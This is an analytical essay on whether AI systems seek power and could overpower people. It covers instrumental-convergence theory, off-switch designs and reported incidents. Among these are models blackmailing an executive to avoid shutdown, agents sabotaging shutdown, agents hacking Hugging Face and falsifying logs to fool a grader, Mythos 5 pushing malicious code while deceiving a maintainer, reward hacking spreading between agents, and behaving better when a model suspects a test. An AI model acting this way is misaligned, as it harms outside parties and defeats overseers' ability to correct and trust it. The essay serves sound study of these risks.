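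Turner has since lost confidence in how people use the theorem. On his website, TurnTrout, he describes the focus on optimal policies as "misleading as an alignment frame". An optimal policy lists the best action in every possible situation, which nobody could compute for the real world, and a trained network may behave quite differently. Turner titled a 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, where "x-risk" means existential risk.

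Turner prefers a later result, which he published with Prasad Tadepalli in 2022. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* does not require the agent to make perfect choices, and also covers agents that choose at random and agents that learn. If changing an agent's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another, and more outcomes are available while it is running than after it shuts down, most settings keep it running. This brings the mathematics closer to real systems, but "most settings" is again a count, and training may favour the exceptions.

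### What randomly chosen desires favour

Gallow approaches the problem using decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires nobody knows. He assigns each possible outcome a random number, independent of the others, for how well it would satisfy Sia's desires. Sia then chooses the action with the highest expected value.

Gallow proves that Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one action as any other, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources or better technology, but he does find three weaker tendencies.

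One is a preference for leaving less to chance, which appears when Sia has at least three options. The value of an action with a guaranteed outcome is a single random number. The value of an action with four equally likely outcomes is the average of four such numbers, which varies less. If desires are normally distributed, the average has half the spread of a single number. The uncertain action is therefore less likely to be the best option, and also less likely to be the worst.

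Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose that she will later choose between a and b, and that she will certainly choose a if she changes her desires. Changing them leads to one outcome, a with changed desires, while keeping them lets her choose whichever of a and b she likes better. If the values she assigns to these three outcomes all come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so she has a two-thirds chance of preferring to keep her desires.

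For a similar reason, she favours actions that give her more choices later. If she can take one of five prizes offered on successive days, today's prize has only a one in five chance of being the best, so she will usually wait.

A preference for later choices is different from a preference for survival. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and she faces the same choice after each round she survives. Playing opens up more future choices, so random desires are more likely to favour playing than stopping. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

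*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the claim that agents tend to keep their goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal is not failing to pursue something it wants, because it no longer wants that thing. But a machine deciding today whether to let its developers change its goal tomorrow still has the old goal, and can foresee that the change would make that goal harder to achieve.

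Gallow's most questionable assumption is that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. In real goals, the values of different outcomes are usually related. Someone who likes having 1,000 paperclips will probably like having 1,001, so steel is useful to them. If the value of every outcome were unrelated to the rest, no material would be useful in general. Gallow's result therefore shows that rationality alone does not make agents seek resources. Their goals must also have some structure, such as wanting more of something. Many goals that people would give a machine have that structure, but "bring me a quart of milk as soon as possible" does not. As Gallow points out, a machine that stopped to gather resources would only deliver the milk later.

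### What training might favour

Defenders of the thesis reply that training may favour the pursuit of power, because resources help an agent succeed at many kinds of tasks. Suppose that developers train an agent to run a hundred simulated companies for a year each. Raising money early, collecting information and getting more computing power would help with nearly all of them, while a trick for selling shoes would help with only one. Training could therefore produce a general habit of acquiring resources, or even make resources a goal in themselves, much as evolution led people to like sweetness for its own sake.

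The same process can teach restraint if developers lower an agent's score when it takes more access or money than its task requires. The result depends on whether they notice, because an agent that oversteps undetected is rewarded for it. An agent also has less reason to gather resources on a short task, since it has less time to use them.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind offered a more formal reply in 2023. They assumed that a trained agent has learned one of the goals that fit its training. Those goals agree about situations the agent has already met, but may disagree about new ones. Krakovna and Kramar proved, under simplifying assumptions, that if a new situation offers a choice between shutdown and many unfamiliar futures, most of these goals would lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Their proof takes account of training, which the earlier theorem was criticised for ignoring,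 but it still treats the goals that fit as similarly likely.

Another reply is that a few power-seeking machines might be enough. If each of 1,000 independently designed systems had a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeking power at humanity's expense, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63 percent. But copies of one model probably all have much the same goals, so the chance that at least one of a million copies would seek power is about the same as the chance that a single copy would.

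For this reason, showing that people *can* build a capable machine that doesn't seek power would not be enough. Jason's essay *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?* argues against the extreme view that AI is too dangerous for anyone to use safely. In response, a commenter asks whether one safe machine would remove nearly all the motivation to build power-seeking ones, and whether anyone could easily police the rest. A company that could earn more from a more aggressive agent would still have a motive to build it.

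### Limited goals

If most goals make power useful, engineers could look for exceptions. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that chess programs are already one. A chess program searches through possible moves, and its goal has no meaning outside the game. Extra computing power would make it search further, but the search would never include hiding its plug. This is right about chess programs, but Omohundro's chess robot chooses among actions in the physical world. Today's AI agents are between the two, since they can run programs, send messages and spend money.

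Bostrom doubts that giving a machine a goal with a natural end point is enough to make it safe. A machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check its count. Suppose that the chance of a miscount is 1 in 1,000 and that each check halves it. The tenth check improves the chance of success by only about one in a million. If the machine loses nothing by checking, it has a reason to continue forever. But if each check carries a penalty of a millionth of the goal's value, it stops after nine. Bostrom's example therefore applies only to machines that have no penalty for using more resources. Engineers could give a machine such a penalty, or a rule that 99.9 percent certainty is good enough.

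A deadline reduces the incentive to seek power too, since a machine that cares only about what happens by this evening would gain little from a plan to take over the world. But companies also want agents for projects that last months, which leave more time for extra power to become useful.

### Rules and off switches

Engineers might instead give a machine a rule against disabling its off switch and penalize it for breaking the rule. But if its task is valuable enough, the machine gains more by disabling the switch than it loses to the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 5 points and the chance of a shutdown is 1 percent. A machine whose task is worth 100 points loses only 1 point on average by leaving the switch alone, so it obeys. If the task is worth 1,000 points, it loses 10 on average, so it does better by breaking the rule.

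An absolute rule cannot be outweighed in this way, but it may have gaps. Omohundro imagines a machine whose makers have forbidden it to change its own program. If changing the program would help it, it might build another machine to make the change. He thinks there are too many such workarounds to block one at a time. That is true if the machine treats the rule as an obstacle. But a machine that cared about the rule's purpose would not look for gaps in it, just as a person who cares about honesty doesn't look for technically permitted ways to deceive a friend.

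Russell's proposal to keep machines uncertain about what people want could remove the conflict. He analysed it in 2017 with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others. Suppose a robot calculates that its plan has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to its owner and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot instead lets an owner who knows the plan's value decide, the owner will allow a good plan and switch the robot off to stop a bad one. This raises the expected value to 0.6 × 10 = 6, which makes the off switch useful to the robot.

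The result depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner decides wrongly in a fraction e of cases, the robot expects 6 − 10e from letting the owner decide, which is better than 2 only if e is below 0.4. The robot must also remain uncertain, because if it becomes sure that the plan is good, any chance of a mistaken shutdown gives it a reason to disable the switch. Finally, it has to care about what its owner wants, which engineers do not yet know how to guarantee.

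In 2015, Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues examined another idea, which is to make a machine indifferent to shutdown by giving it the same score when it is off as it would have expected if it had stayed on. Such a machine gains nothing by disabling its off switch, but it also gains nothing by keeping the switch working or by including one in any new machine it builds.

Whether a machine seeks power may depend as much on its opportunities as on its design. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence, but concludes that the thesis is little help in predicting what an agent will do if its final goals are unknown. The thesis is more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A weak machine that tries to seize power will probably fail and lose what it has, so cooperation serves most of its goals better.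 Bostrom describes a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi, and which helps people as long as this brings it more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, he writes, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn".

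## What AI systems have done against instructions

People who fear a rebellion can now point to real cases as well as theory. But a model can break an instruction simply because it misread it, so not every failure supports the fear. A case is stronger evidence the more of these features it has:

- The system did something harmful that nobody had asked for, so the case is not just misuse by a person.
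- It carried on after somebody corrected it.
- It hid what it was doing, which suggests it could tell that people would object.
- It or similar systems acted the same way in other settings, so a quirk of one test can't explain the conduct.

### The experiments of 2025

Two experiments from 2025 made the fear widely known, though the models in them are now out of date. In one, Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in a simulated office. In the best-known scenario, a model handled email for an invented firm. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 percent.

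Models from rival companies all tried blackmail, though nobody had asked them to. Telling them not to blackmail made it less common but did not end it. The study's main weakness is its artificial set-up. The researchers placed the threat and the secret side by side and deliberately left the models almost no harmless way to protect their goals. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

Palisade Research, a Californian nonprofit, ran the other experiment. A model worked through simple mathematics problems until a message warned that requesting the next one would shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade also instructed o3 to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

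Avoiding shutdown can help a machine finish its task, as the coffee robot illustrates. But Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a simpler explanation for o3's behaviour, that its instructions were ambiguous. The model was told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which came first. When they told o3 that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. Palisade then tested more models, some with explicit instructions not to interfere, and found sabotage rates as high as 97 percent. Ambiguity therefore seems to explain o3's behaviour, but perhaps not every model's.

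Later models have done better on such tests. Anthropic reported that its models from late 2025 onwards almost never used blackmail in the office scenarios. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models work as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research, although two of them often refused to help with it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Claude Mythos Preview did not start any sabotage. But when testers gave it a record in which sabotage was already under way, it continued the sabotage twice as often as earlier models and often disguised what it was doing.

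### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the break-in as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a particular software flaw to break into a program. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards and meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of Hugging Face's working systems and copied private code. OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious until 19 July. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

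Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible and wanted to trick the program that would score them. They hoped that Hugging Face held information about how the scoring program worked. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring program, and 21 wanted to help the other agents.

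The agents were clearly not asked to cause this harm. Their instructions allowed them to use only the intended flaw, and many recognised that they were going beyond those instructions. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access, because it thought this would probably be unwanted contact or social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system).

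There is less evidence of defiance. On 5 July OpenAI shut down the service that earlier agents were using to exchange messages, then blocked the routes they had taken. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board. But these agents were new copies that nobody had told to stop, so they were overcoming an obstacle rather than disobeying a correction.

The agents tried to conceal things, mostly from the scoring program. They wrongly believed that it would read the record of their actions, so they worked out how to falsify that record. About 7 percent of the transcripts contain falsified entries, all of them small trials. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people. But no agent alerted a human, and in about 1,300 transcripts, only three to six agents considered it.

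According to OpenAI's own analysis, 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones no model had ever solved. Only 198 of the test's 898 tasks fell into that group, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

OpenAI also found that training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent broke into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and received a high score, which strengthened the behaviour. Such intrusions became more common as training went on. This example comes from one of the most capable models, whereas Thorstad had objected that many examples of faulty rewards come from very simple systems.

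Outside ExploitGym, agents had been leaving one another unauthorised messages during training since May. Clark (2026) also describes in *Import AI 472* how agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's put 18,000 posts on a German message board during a task that involved retrieving web pages. OpenAI replies that its products have protections that the test lacked. In its experiments, the instructions and software that accompany its products made models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task.

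Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had seven models try to break into simulated company networks. It deliberately let them use the internet and switched off safeguards against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, took 17 of these actions. It went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35.

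In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It invented people to vouch for the code and pressed the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The concealment was worse than in the Hugging Face attack, because the targets were people. When another user warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied any wrongdoing, then submitted a new malicious version while claiming to have corrected an accident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). The agent therefore continued despite an objection, though it came from a stranger and not from the people running the test.

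AISI accepts part of the blame. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had assumed that alignment training made the instruction unnecessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. But Mythos 5 behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task legitimately.

The agent's written reasoning included doubts about whether its surroundings were real. At one point it described the website as "more likely" to be genuine, but it still concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI's researchers later replayed the scenario in a simulation to test how much this conclusion mattered. They gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm.

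In some replays, researchers changed the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the rate of attack (The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The paper also reports similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

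Anthropic analyzed the conduct itself and judged it severe (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*). Its researchers restarted the scenario from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The other models' lower rates show that the situation alone did not make an attack inevitable.

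Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three similar incidents in the company's own tests, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers. Anthropic later raised the count to four. These incidents are weaker evidence because Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. Someone had connected the test to the internet by mistake.

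### How cheating spreads between agents

Most research on misconduct tests one model at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write a short program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. The agents were told not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to report a task they could not complete.

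The table shows the share of agents that cheated in several of the experiments.

| Situation of the agent | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Worked alone | 7% |
| Saw only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| Saw a cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| In a network of 256, had a neighbour that cheated | 44% |
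| In a network of 256, had no neighbour that cheated | 2% |

The 94 percent and 44 percent figures measure different things. In the team experiments, agents saw a record showing that the system had accepted the cheat. In the networks, agents saw their neighbours' code without a record that the system had accepted it, so they had less reason to think cheating was allowed.

Apparent permission seems to explain much of the effect. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts any code that passes the tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do it. The instructions then conflicted, as they had in Palisade's shutdown tests. A warning from an honest agent greatly reduced copying if it came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent copied one that the system had already accepted.

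The results differ between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did in another team's experiments. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Google DeepMind researchers asked 100 agents to work together on proofs of 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers had only wanted to see how a group of agents collaborates. After one agent found a way to fool the checker, cheating spread and the group "solved" the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes, as tbreak (2026) reports. About 24 percent of the agents objected by examining the fake proofs, warning others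 and filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

It is unclear why none of the agents in the Hugging Face attack did the same. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that an agent was unlikely to find that message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. If so, most of the honest agents would never have seen it.

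In these cases, a model breaks a rule to get a better score. Such cheating is common, and UK AISI found it in all of its tests of hacking ability. Most of it harms nobody outside the test, so it meets the condition of being widespread much better than that of being harmful.

### When a model suspects a test

Models, like people, may behave better when they know they are being watched. In a version of the office experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was in a test.

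This makes good results hard to interpret. Let s be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, t its rate of misconduct in those runs, and r its rate in the others. A tester measures

s × t + (1 − s) × r.

Claude Opus 4 had one rate when it took the scenario to be real and a lower one when it took it to be a test. At those rates, if the share of runs it took to be tests (s) rose from 20 to 80 percent, the measured rate would fall from about 45 percent to about 16 percent. The model would seem to have improved greatly, although it would behave no better in situations it took to be real. The office scenario is now famous, so later models may recognise it from their training data.

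Researchers have tried to correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested by weakening the internal patterns that accompany it. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The models that came after Mythos 5 attacked less in replays of the July incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models noticed that they were in a test.

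A bad test result can also be less alarming if the model suspected it was being tested. Shooting people in a video game doesn't make someone a murderer, and a model that sincerely believes its victims are invented might likewise not harm real people. This is the best defence of Mythos 5, which often described its targets as simulated in its reasoning.

The replays count against that defence. Honest mistakes about what is real should go in both directions, but the model never wrongly argued that a simulated target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that its reasons for thinking the targets were simulated were invalid. It may have reached that conclusion because it allowed the model to continue, and a model that reasons like this could do the same outside a test. They therefore recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. The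 maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive in July was real, even if the model believed otherwise.

### Power-seeking, eagerness or imitation

These incidents could be early signs of power-seeking, the result of an excessive drive to complete tasks, or imitation of the many stories in which an AI turns on people. If the cause is power-seeking for its own sake, a system should keep acquiring power after its task is done. If the cause is the drive to complete tasks, the system should misbehave mostly when it can't succeed honestly. If the cause is imitation, it should misbehave mostly in situations that resemble a story.

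Eagerness to complete the task best explains most of this behaviour. The agents in the Hugging Face attack mostly had impossible tasks, and AISI concludes that Mythos 5 was trying to solve its challenge. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that agents can cause damage without an agenda of their own. It quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who traces the behaviour to a much older problem of systems finding unexpected shortcuts. The runs in which Mythos 5 attacked even though it could have succeeded honestly are an exception.

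Agents that act out of eagerness can still seek power as a means. Of the 100 agents that Wijk and colleagues examined, 66 joined the attack partly to gain passwords or computing systems that agents could share. Nobody had given them power as a goal. They sought it because it was useful, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. These cases lack the attempt to keep power that the theory's most worried supporters expect, and Wijk and colleagues do not list lasting control among the agents' motives. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs in failure, because the results would help the others. This is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive, but it is not reassuring, because a group whose members will sacrifice themselves can do things that a group of selfish agents can't.

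The office blackmail is the most likely case of imitation, since its plot could come from a thriller. Some experimental evidence also supports the imitation explanation. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a critical blog post, quotes an Anthropic paper on models that learned to cheat during training and then misbehaved in other ways. The paper suggests that the models had learned from human writing that cheating and bad character go together. Adding one line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable there broke this link. The paper also found signs that earlier research papers about misaligned AI had influenced the models. The blogger objects that developers have not really solved a problem if they can solve it only by rewording a prompt.

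Stories about rebellious machines explain much less about the Hugging Face attack, in which agents mainly copied one another. Redwood Research suggests that OpenAI's training for teamwork taught agents to go along with whatever other agents asked. Even if a model with access to real email is only imitating a blackmailer, it does the same damage as one that intends the blackmail.

On either reading, the incidents are evidence about what more capable systems might do. One of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one.

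### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would have stopped them.

METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some of the evidence was available only to METR, including examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

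The review and the July incidents are compatible, because a model can be willing to deceive a stranger but unable to do anything catastrophic. But a risk that is low because models lack ability will not stay low if they keep improving as fast as they have in METR's own tests.

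## Whether greater intelligence would let machines overpower people

The last of the four claims is that machines would win a conflict with people. That depends largely on how much power greater ability would give them.

### The argument from other species

Chimpanzees are stronger than people for their size, yet people decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. Many writers on AI attribute this power to human intelligence. They conclude that people should be wary of building machines more intelligent than themselves, because such machines could gain similar power over people.

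Carlsmith calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. People don't fully control other species either; most large cities, for example, have failed to get rid of their rats. More importantly, chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can decide a great deal about how they build AI and what they let it do.

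Intelligence alone does not explain human power. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people were few and changed their surroundings little, although their brains were much like ours. They lacked the tools, knowledge and large organised groups that later generations built up. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people lived on fish and nardoo, a plant the explorers did not know how to prepare safely. Carlsmith thinks an untaught human alone would do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

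These doubts count against the idea that a machine would overpower people through intelligence alone, but they are less reassuring about the machines people are building. A language model starts with much of what people have written, so it doesn't need thousands of years to build up a culture. Its numbers can also grow quickly, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI systems able to copy themselves could come to outnumber people. But machines start without land, factories, hands or legal rights.

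*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares people to five-year-olds who plot to trap a parent in a bedroom so they can eat ice cream. The plot fails because the children don't know what trapping an adult would take. The comparison makes it plausible that a large enough gap in planning ability would be decisive, but not that a machine's lead would be that large. The two situations also differ because the parent owns the house, whereas the first very capable machines will run in buildings that people own.

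### Three ways to lose control

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists the "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument among the three most popular objections to fears of extinction. According to this argument, people will have many chances to step in before a machine becomes too powerful. The number of chances depends on how people lose control.

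| Path | What must be true | Where people could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| One machine gains a decisive lead | It improves faster than rivals can copy it, seeks power, and turns its ability into force before anyone reacts | Before each increase in ability, at the data centre, or with rival AIs and armies |
| Many machines act together | They share a goal or a flaw, can communicate, and have access to important systems | By using varied models, limiting each one's access and monitoring their messages |
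| People hand over control gradually | Machines do the work better, competition punishes those who hold back, and people lose the means to reverse it | Each time they delegate a decision, and for as long as they can replace the machine |

Whether a lead is decisive depends on the pace of progress. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon has, a project six months ahead of its rival is about three times as capable by that measure. If machines sped up their own improvement until ability doubled every month, the same lead would make the project 64 times as capable.

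The machine would still have to turn its lead into force. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could find and destroy a country's missile submarines, or build a perfect missile defence, and so cancel out its nuclear weapons. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Others expect spying to erase any lead. But states that fear falling behind may neglect safety, and in a crisis even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make them quick to fire.

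The best time to stop a machine from gaining a decisive lead is before it exists. In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree to limit how intelligent their systems become and to put safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Such a limit protects people only if every company capable of exceeding it complies.

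If many machines act together, none of them has to be far more intelligent than people. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and no person had planned it. Carlsmith's version of the argument requires only that the machines' separate attempts to gain power together disempower humanity. He supposes that they would first do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage. That would probably warn people, unless the machines held back until they could win.

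### A gradual handover

Letting machines do more work does not by itself disempower anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that people lose their authority permanently only when they have no realistic way to recover it. Until then, they can overrule the machine, replace it or change the institutions that rely on it.

People can lose those options through lack of practice. On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of an Air France jet switched itself off over the Atlantic after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors. The pilots had little training in flying by hand at that height. They stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. People might likewise keep the formal right to take over a company or a power grid but no longer know how to run it.

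People could also lose their bargaining power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve their citizens partly because they need citizens' labour and taxes. If machines provided most of a state's income and security, officials could have less reason to listen to citizens, even if citizens kept the vote.

Some people would welcome a handover to AI, and their view became the subject of a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that executives opposed a view said to be common inside Anthropic, that humanity should leave some decisions to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei denied holding this view. He wrote that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls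 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He distinguished government by AI from automating tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug.

In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that Amodei's writings and other Anthropic leaders' statements conflict with this disavowal. Williams also cites Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta has said that people "should not be okay" with a handover, Common Dreams reports.

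Control could pass to machines gradually without anyone wanting it to, so who is right about Amodei matters less than it seems. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) observes that the industry finds it increasingly hard to distinguish machines that govern from machines that do more of people's work and decision-making. A bank that lets AI approve loans has only automated a task, but if every bank does so, machines decide who can buy a house. In *AI #196* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz asks how people could build very powerful AI without handing it power, and suggests that if they can't, perhaps they shouldn't build it.

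### The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story, not meant as a forecast, about how one AI could take over. The AI, called Sable, escapes from the company that made it and gains money and human helpers over the internet. It then releases a virus that spreads easily and seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers. People turn to Sable for cures and give it more and more resources, until they can no longer stop it.

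The reviewer for The Argument accepts that a vastly better planner would defeat people, which many readers doubt. She finds the book weaker on two assumptions it barely defends. One is that nobody could build a machine that is superintelligent at answering questions but has no long-term goals of its own. The other is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. That would be true if a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight, but she calls this the weakest part of the argument.

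The virus step is also doubtful, because biology rarely works as planned the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the details don't matter, since a chess beginner can't name the move that will beat them either. But most plans for defeating humanity involve laboratories, factories or weapons, so Pinker's point about the need for experiments applies to many of the alternatives too.

### Switching it off

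To switch off a dangerous machine, people have to notice the danger, find every copy and be willing to do without it. OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious about the attack on Hugging Face until six days after it ended. Many copies are hard to find completely. If each of 100 copies independently has a 99 percent chance of being found, the chance of finding them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The computer worm Conficker, which appeared in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of machines in 2015, although specialists around the world had worked together against it.

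A large AI model is easier to find than a computer worm because it needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international ban with a record of every data centre. The record would have to exist before a model escaped, and it would help less if later models ran well on ordinary computers.

People may also be unwilling to switch the machine off. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, which grounded flights and forced hospitals to postpone operations. A government that shut down an AI that hospitals, banks and airports relied on would knowingly cause similar disruption, and for longer. If people have gradually handed this much control to a machine, it may not need to resist being switched off.

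### Bodies, institutions and resources

A machine without a body could still persuade or pay people to work for it. The stronger objection is that computers need power stations, spare parts and new chips, which for now people have to provide. One of the most advanced machines for printing chips has more than 100,000 parts, which come from suppliers in many countries. A machine that killed its human workers before robots could replace them would soon lose its electricity, so people are protected for as long as machines depend on their labour.

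Power also comes from institutions. The cleverest people rarely run countries, because a ruler needs others to obey. Hernán Cortés captured the Aztec capital in 1521 with about a thousand Spaniards, who were no more intelligent than the people they defeated. They had steel and horses, and smallpox had weakened the Aztecs, but they also had tens of thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule. A machine would probably need allies too, and could find them among people who expect its help against their rivals.

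### Rival machines and trade

Other AIs might stop a machine that tried to take over. The economist Joshua Gans has argued that a machine with the goal of making paperclips might not even try to seize resources, because it could not control the other AIs it would need to do so. But copies of one model may share a goal, and even rivals can cooperate at someone else's expense. Russia, Prussia and Austria distrusted one another, yet they divided all of Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795.

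Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that a superintelligence that cared nothing for people might still prefer trade to theft. Suppose a machine wants zinc that people own. It gains 6 if it buys the zinc and 10 if it steals the zinc and goes unpunished, but it loses 5 if people punish it. It will buy the zinc if it expects to be punished for stealing. For it to expect that, people must be able to punish it, and they must lose less by doing so than by putting up with the theft.

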